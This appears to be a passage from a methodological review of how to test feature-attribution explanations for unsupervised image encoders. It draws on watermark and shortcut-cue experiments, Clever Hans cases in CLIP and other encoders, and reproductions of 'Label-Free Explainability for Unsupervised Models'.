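The choice of mark depends on the loss. An autoencoder gains nothing from encoding a mark that appears in every image, because the decoder can always draw it. But if a white 5 × 5 square appears on a black corner of half the digits at random, the best constant guess for its pixels is 0.5, so ignoring the square adds 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 to the squared error per image. For SimCLR, a mark must differ between images and remain visible in both variants. If every photograph in a batch has its own pattern, the encoder can match the variants by pattern alone.

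Step 3 establishes the right answer by intervention. It also avoids most of the damage that masking does, because the marked and unmarked images both resemble the first encoder's training data.

The encoder trained on clean images is essential, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues found with classifiers in *Feature salience* (2026). They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images, but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

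Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, highlighted the watermark both in these networks and in the others, including those that had never trained on a watermark. Testing only these networks would have made the methods appear to work. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area (R² > 0.45), while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter. The methods also gave the watermark much less importance when the images encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

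Part of this importance may be correct, however. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on the images where most dogs had one, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues judge a score by whether the feature carries information about the class, but faithfulness requires only that the model depends on the feature, even if the feature is uninformative. Measuring how much the watermark changed each network's output, as in step 3, would show how much of the importance was correct.

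A tester can also vary how many training images carry the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this with a patch in CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs, ships and cars. As the patch became more common in training, it contained a growing share of the 10% of pixels ranked most important. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained a classifier of horses and zebras on varying numbers of watermarked images. The watermark's importance rank showed early that the classifier depended on it, but was a poor measure of how much. Once more than 25% of the images had the watermark, its average rank among 12 segments improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%.

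These are all supervised models. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) comes closer to encoders trained without labels. It stamps chest X-rays with a different symbol for each of five labels. 81% of the training images get the correct symbols, 9% get the wrong ones and 10% get none. One test set puts a label's symbol on every X-ray that has the label, and another puts it on every X-ray that doesn't. A model that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. The difference between the two accuracies would measure how much the model depends on the symbols, and testers could compare importance scores with it.

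### Cues that encoders had already picked up

Researchers can also look for an accidental cue and then check it. They call reliance on such a cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to its handler's posture and expression.

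In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for Clever Hans effects in four encoders: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. They used BiLRP, which splits the similarity of two images among pairs of regions.

#### X-rays

A linear classifier using PubMedCLIP's representations detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%. BiLRP attributed the similarity between two positive scans to text-like annotations printed on both. The dataset's scans came from two sources. The classifier correctly classified every scan from one source, a US National Institutes of Health collection that contained only negative scans. On the other source, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the COVID-negative scans as positive.

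This result fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the two sources differ in more than their annotations, and the test did not remove the annotations and encode the scans again. The 40% also represents only 10 of 25 scans.

#### Trucks and fish

The evidence from everyday photographs is better. For pairs of garbage truck photographs, BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For pairs of fish photographs, all three models relied on the people holding the fish.

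Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each encoder to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They then inserted a similar logo into every truck picture. For fish, they kept only the pictures with people and reweighted the classes, so that a person's presence no longer indicated the species. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
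|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo result is strong confirmation of the BiLRP maps because they predicted which encoder the logo would affect and how. Only CLIP's accuracy fell noticeably, and 55.1% of its errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. The logo's salience can't explain why BiLRP highlighted it for CLIP, since BiLRP didn't highlight it for SimCLR or Barlow Twins. Removing the ten of CLIP's internal feature maps that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%. Removing twenty lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so it is easy to remove too many.

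The fish result is less clear because it compares different pictures with and without people, and the two sets also differ in other ways. SimCLR was no more accurate on pictures without people than on pictures with them. The errors are more informative than the accuracies. On pictures with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were confusions with the six species people most often hold, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

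#### An anomaly detector and its resizing software

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined detectors of manufacturing defects, including a simple one called D2Neighbors, which scores a product photograph by its squared distance from the nearest photographs of intact products. Its F1 score averaged 0.92 across five kinds of product, such as bottles and toothbrushes. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

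Relevance propagation mostly highlighted the defects, but also some of the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues divided the score among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, which are fine detail such as specks and wood grain.

If a photograph differs from its nearest neighbour in only two adjacent pixels, by 3 in one and 1 in the other, its score is the squared distance, 9 + 1 = 10. The average difference, 2, contributes 2² + 2² = 8, and the fine detail, the remaining ±1, contributes 2. Smoothing that replaces both differences with their average therefore lowers the score from 10 to 8.

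Kauffmann and colleagues made a similar change by shrinking the photographs with better software, which smooths the fine detail instead of skipping pixels. These are the average F1 scores, where the last column adds a blur before both training and testing:

| Detector | Original resizing | Better resizing | Better resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
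| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

PatchCore, a more advanced detector, compares image patches through a pre-trained network. With squared differences, the share of defects D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the photographs had become cleaner.

This confirms that the anomaly scores depended on fine detail, but not that the detector needed that detail to tell defective products from intact ones. Smoothing lowered every photograph's score, so many defects would have fallen below a fixed threshold even if they still ranked above the intact products. Comparing the AUROC before and after smoothing would show whether the ranking got worse, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

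### Are planted cues too easy?

A watermark is compact, has sharp edges and often sits in the same place. The fine detail in the product photographs covered the whole image, and a pixel map alone showed only a vague contribution from the background. An explanation method could find every watermark and still miss a cue spread across the whole image.

Defenders of easy tests usually reply that failing one is still informative. If a mark demonstrably changes the representation and a method ranks it below the untouched background, there is little reason to trust the method with a subtler cue. This is fair, provided the tester first rules out other causes. For example, a black mark scores zero with a black baseline, and when the target function is the inner product, a feature can receive no importance because another feature cancels its effect. Such failures still matter to a user with the same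 settings, but a different baseline or target function might fix them.

That reply applies only to failed tests, though. Passing a test with a bright watermark is weak evidence that a method works even for watermarks, because Clark and colleagues found that the methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. Harder planted features would help with both problems. A tester could plant a faint texture over the whole image, or a slight change in brightness, and include an equally visible mark that appears at random and that the encoder has learned to ignore. SimCLR's colour changes and blurring can accidentally remove the planted texture from the variants before the encoder can learn it, so the tester has to carry out the intervention in step 3 before judging the explanation.

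## Comparing explanations between encoders and between latent units

Researchers use explanations to compare models. If two encoders depend on different parts of the same image, their importance scores should differ. But scores can also differ because of random variation in training or in the attribution method, so a comparison needs its own controls.

### Four training tasks on the same digits

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained four encoders on MNIST with the same layers. Three belonged to autoencoders that learned, respectively, to reproduce the image, remove noise from it, and fill in missing pixels (inpainting). The fourth learned from labels, with an extra layer that turned its four-number representation into probabilities for the ten digits.

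They explained each encoder with Gradient SHAP on the inner product. To compare two encoders, they calculated the Pearson correlation between their scores over all pixels of all test images together, and averaged it over five runs. Pariza and colleagues and Langezaal and colleagues repeated this, and the latter also tried Integrated Gradients (IG):

| Encoders compared | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Pariza and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues, IG |
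|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, denoising | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Reconstruction, inpainting | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Denoising, inpainting | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Reconstruction, classification | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Denoising, classification | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Inpainting, classification | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The example scores from deep nearest neighbours agreed much less, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.12 in the original, 0.06 to 0.13 for Pariza and colleagues, and 0.07 to 0.17 for Langezaal and colleagues. Papp and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, also report moderate correlations for features and low ones for examples.

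Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that different training tasks do not produce interchangeable representations. They add that labels make no special difference to feature importance, because the classifier's maps agree with the autoencoders' maps about as well as the autoencoders' maps agree with each other.

That second conclusion depends on the attribution method. With Gradient SHAP, the average correlation is 0.34 for pairs of autoencoders and 0.39 for pairs that include the classifier. With Integrated Gradients, the averages are 0.45 and 0.38, so the classifier now looks less similar to the autoencoders than they are to each other.

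Crabbé and van der Schaar think labels do matter for example-importance explanations, because the classifier's correlations with the other encoders were the lowest. Pariza and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than their verdict of "reproduced" suggests. The correlation between their reconstruction and denoising encoders was 0.09, the same as for two of the three pairs that include the classifier.

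A higher average correlation does not imply that an explanation method is better, since a method that ignored the encoder and returned the image itself would have a correlation of 1. Langezaal and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Integrated Gradients is the better method, partly because its average correlation was higher (0.406 against 0.379).

#### A fifth encoder

Langezaal and colleagues added a stacked capsule autoencoder, which describes an image as a set of parts, each with a position, a probability of being present, a colour and a template of its shape. Its feature importance scores, computed with Gradient SHAP, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.43 with those of the other four encoders. For example importance scores, computed with nearest neighbours, the correlations were 0.05 to 0.10.

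In their table, its maps agree about equally well with those of the inpainting encoder (0.41) and the classification encoder (0.43), with standard deviations of about 0.02. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that the maps agree best with the inpainting encoder's, which they suggest may be because both models have to deal with hidden parts of the image.

To compute the scores, they joined all the parts' numbers into one long vector, so the inner product may depend on the units the network happens to use for positions and templates.

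### The same-task control

The published tables leave the diagonal empty, so they don't show how closely two denoising encoders agree when they differ only in their random seed. Without that figure, a correlation of 0.39 between tasks is hard to interpret.

Suppose every map is the sum of a part that depends on the training task and an unrelated part that depends on the seed. If r_AB is the correlation between encoders trained on tasks A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between seeds within each task, then the correlation between the task-dependent parts is

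r_AB / √(r_AA r_BB)

We can't tell from the published numbers how much the task matters when explanations correlate at 0.39 between tasks. If two seeds of the same task correlate at 0.42, the ratio is 0.39/0.42 = 0.93, and the task hardly matters. If they correlate at 0.90, the ratio is 0.43, and the task matters a lot.

The control should need no extra training, since five runs produce five encoders per task, which make ten same-task pairs. The tester should also explain one encoder twice, because Gradient SHAP samples random points and can give different results each time.

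The correlation to expect between unrelated maps is also unknown. Black pixels score zero for every encoder because the baseline is black. Suppose 150 of the 784 pixels contain ink, and two maps give those pixels unrelated random scores whose mean equals their standard deviation. The correlation over the whole image is about 0.45 because both maps are zero in the same places. As in the weight-randomisation test, comparing only ink pixels would remove this effect.

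Pearson correlation can understate how well two encoders agree on example importance. Each training example's score is one divided by its distance from the input, so a few very close neighbours dominate the correlation. Suppose encoder A places five training images at distances 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 from the input, and encoder B swaps the first two distances. The scores are 100, 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for A, and 10, 100, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for B. Their Pearson correlation is −0.07, though their rank correlation is 0.90.

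The evidence from the pictures is also mixed. Crabbé and van der Schaar write that the top training example is rarely similar across tasks. Pariza and colleagues could not confirm this, because most of their top examples showed the correct digit regardless of the task.

Even in a well-controlled comparison, a difference in importance maps would not prove that two representations aren't interchangeable, because stretching a latent space can change the importance scores without changing the information it contains. A more direct test is to fit a linear function, plus a constant, from one encoder's four latent values to the other's, and then check how well the second encoder's decoder reconstructs new digits from the result.

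### The comparison with human gaze

Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that the gaze maps of two people typically correlate about as strongly as the maps of two of their encoders. They conclude that encoders trained on different tasks attend to different parts of an image, as two people do.

The figures come from *Empirical Validation of the Saliency-based Model of Visual Attention* (2004), in which Ouerhani, von Wartburg and colleagues tracked the eyes of seven people. For one mountain landscape, they list the correlations for all 21 pairs of viewers, which range from 0.19 to 0.72 and average 0.41. Only eight lie between 0.31 and 0.44.

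All seven people had the same instruction, "just look at the image", so the comparison resembles the missing same-task control. It weakens the original conclusion because, if viewers with the same task agree at only 0.41, similar agreement between encoders is not evidence that their tasks made them different.

The numbers aren't really comparable, though. Ouerhani and colleagues replaced each point where the eyes rested with a wide blur, so neighbouring points overlap even when they don't coincide. The encoders' maps have a separate score for each pixel of a mostly black image.

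### One map for each latent unit

The inner product combines all the latent coordinates, or units, into one map. In β-VAEs and TC-VAEs, each unit is meant to have its own meaning, so a map for each unit might show what it encodes. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this with three units for MNIST and six for dSprites, a dataset of generated simple shapes that vary in properties such as position, scale and rotation.

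"Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models" applies Gradient SHAP to each latent unit's mean μⱼ(x) and averages the Pearson correlation between the resulting importance maps over all pairs of units. A higher β pushes the units harder to encode separate properties of the image. If units that encode separate properties also depend on separate pixels, the correlation should fall as β rises from 1 to 5 to 10.

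As β increased, overlap tended to fall slightly on MNIST (rank correlation −0.15) and rise moderately on dSprites (+0.43). The maps were hard to read even for the VAE with the least overlap on each dataset. One unit responded to a digit but not to a similar one, and another responded to the inside of a square in one image but to its edges in a similar image.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that separate properties can depend on the same pixels. Both the position and scale of a shape can be read from its edges. For a bar with left edge l and right edge r, the position is (l + r)/2 and the width is r − l. The gradients with respect to the two edges are (½, ½) for position and (−1, 1) for width, so two units that encode these properties depend on the same two edges.

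The published overlap formula uses signed scores, so it can give zero overlap for units that use identical pixels. In the same example, the Pearson correlation between (½, ½) and (−1, 1), with zeros everywhere else, is 0. A VAE can also reverse the sign of a unit if its decoder reverses it back, which turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8. Using the absolute values of the scores would avoid both problems.

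#### How many VAEs

The paper describes 20 VAEs of each type for each β, or 120 per dataset. Langezaal and colleagues found only 5 runs in the code, which would make 30 per dataset. If each VAE contributes one overlap value, a correlation at least as strong as −0.15 would occur by chance about 10% of the time with 120 VAEs and 43% of the time with 30. A correlation as strong as the one on dSprites would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, even with 30 VAEs.

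Langezaal and colleagues used five runs, and overlap rose with β in every case except the TC-VAE on MNIST. Their plots looked quite different from the originals, and they warn against drawing a specific conclusion from them. The original authors told them that VAEs are extremely unstable and hard to seed. Pariza and colleagues saw no strong fall in overlap either. So a higher β doesn't reliably separate the maps, but whether it increases their overlap is uncertain.

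### Training an encoder to have smoother maps

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest controlling the maps during training with an attribution prior, a penalty on the importance scores themselves. Pariza and colleagues tried one from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They added λΩ to the VAE's loss, where

Ω = Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|

and φᵢ,ⱼ is the score of the pixel in row i and column j. The penalty favours smooth maps. A row of scores 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 costs 7, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 costs only 2.

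On MNIST, overlap between the units' maps now fell clearly as β rose, for all four values of λ that Pariza and colleagues tried. For a handwritten 6, one unit's map covered the bottom right and another's covered the top and left. They conclude that the maps identify each unit's role better and that the original claim does not hold for VAEs trained this way.

As with training on masked inputs, the new maps describe a different model, though they may still be faithful to it. If its units divide the digit between them, masking the bottom right of the 6 should change the first unit much more than the second. Pariza and colleagues don't report this test.

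The latent shifts reported for the whole representation show no consistent gain. With the strongest penalty, the share of the final shift produced by the top 20% of pixels rose from 56% to 67% for the TC-VAE with β = 1, but fell from 72% to 63% for the β-VAE with β = 5.

The encoder can also lower the penalty without dividing up the digit, by placing digits closer to the black image. This works because a unit's scores sum to the difference between its values for the digit and for the black baseline, and halving every score halves Ω. In five of the six combinations of VAE type and β, the shift from a digit to a black image was smaller with the strongest penalty than with none. For the TC-VAE with β = 1, it fell from 28.35 to 19.24.

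It isn't clear how much the penalty reduced reconstruction quality. The table lists the same test loss for the β-VAE and the TC-VAE in all twelve settings, probably because someone copied one set of figures.

Pariza and colleagues did not try the penalty on dSprites, where overlap increased with β. dSprites would be a harder test because units that encode position and units that encode scale both need the edges. Forcing their maps to differ could make the units worse at encoding those properties.

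Changing a model to make it explainable can still be a sensible goal. Madsen and colleagues point out that many networks can perform equally well, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of them. Their training method fixes in advance the set of concepts, how to compute attributions and what "absent" means, while the weights still vary from run to run. A smoothness penalty fixes much less, because it doesn't specify what any unit should encode.

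### How much explanations change with the seed

The more recent *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) comes closer to the missing control. It compares the visual concepts used by pairs of networks that started as a masked autoencoder or as DINO, another self-supervised encoder, and were then fine-tuned on bird photographs. Two DINO networks with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and the masked autoencoder. The original training task therefore made a fairly small difference beyond that of the seed.

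However, the seeds affected only the fine-tuning. Two DINO encoders trained separately from scratch would probably have an agreement below 0.89, so the gap attributable to the task would be smaller.

The four original MNIST encoders shared an architecture, which may also explain some of the agreement between their maps. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) compared how well encoders cluster various datasets. Encoders with the same architecture but different training losses usually had more similar patterns of success than encoders with the same loss but different architectures.

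Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that broad patterns are more stable across seeds than exact rankings. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) used four seeds to train a network that plans delivery routes. The most important stop was the same for about half of the seed pairs, while the most important family of features matched in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For image classifiers, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found that correlations based on ranking whole regions were stable across seeds, though it notes that attribution maps can vary.

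Models that perform similarly can have different explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different input features, and the initial weights were the largest source of variation.

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to describe another network's activations with a few active units at a time. How often its individual units recur across training runs seems to depend on its size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained one with only 15 units on a language model's activations, using five seeds. On average, 93.3% of the units had a close match in another run, compared with about 30% reported for large sparse autoencoders.

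*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that units can score highly on interpretability even when the language model has random weights, but that those units don't reappear with a new seed. It therefore proposes stability across seeds as an additional sign of faithfulness. Stability alone isn't enough, because an edge filter that ignored the encoder would give the same map for every seed.

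Two encoders may depend on different pixels, so instability doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. A tester can check this by masking the regions highlighted in each map and passing the masked images through both encoders. Suppose one encoder's map highlights the loop of a 6 and the other's highlights the stem. If the maps are right, masking the loop should produce a larger share of the final latent shift in the first encoder, and masking the stem should do so in the second. If both encoders react to the two masks in the same way, the difference between the maps probably comes from the attribution method.
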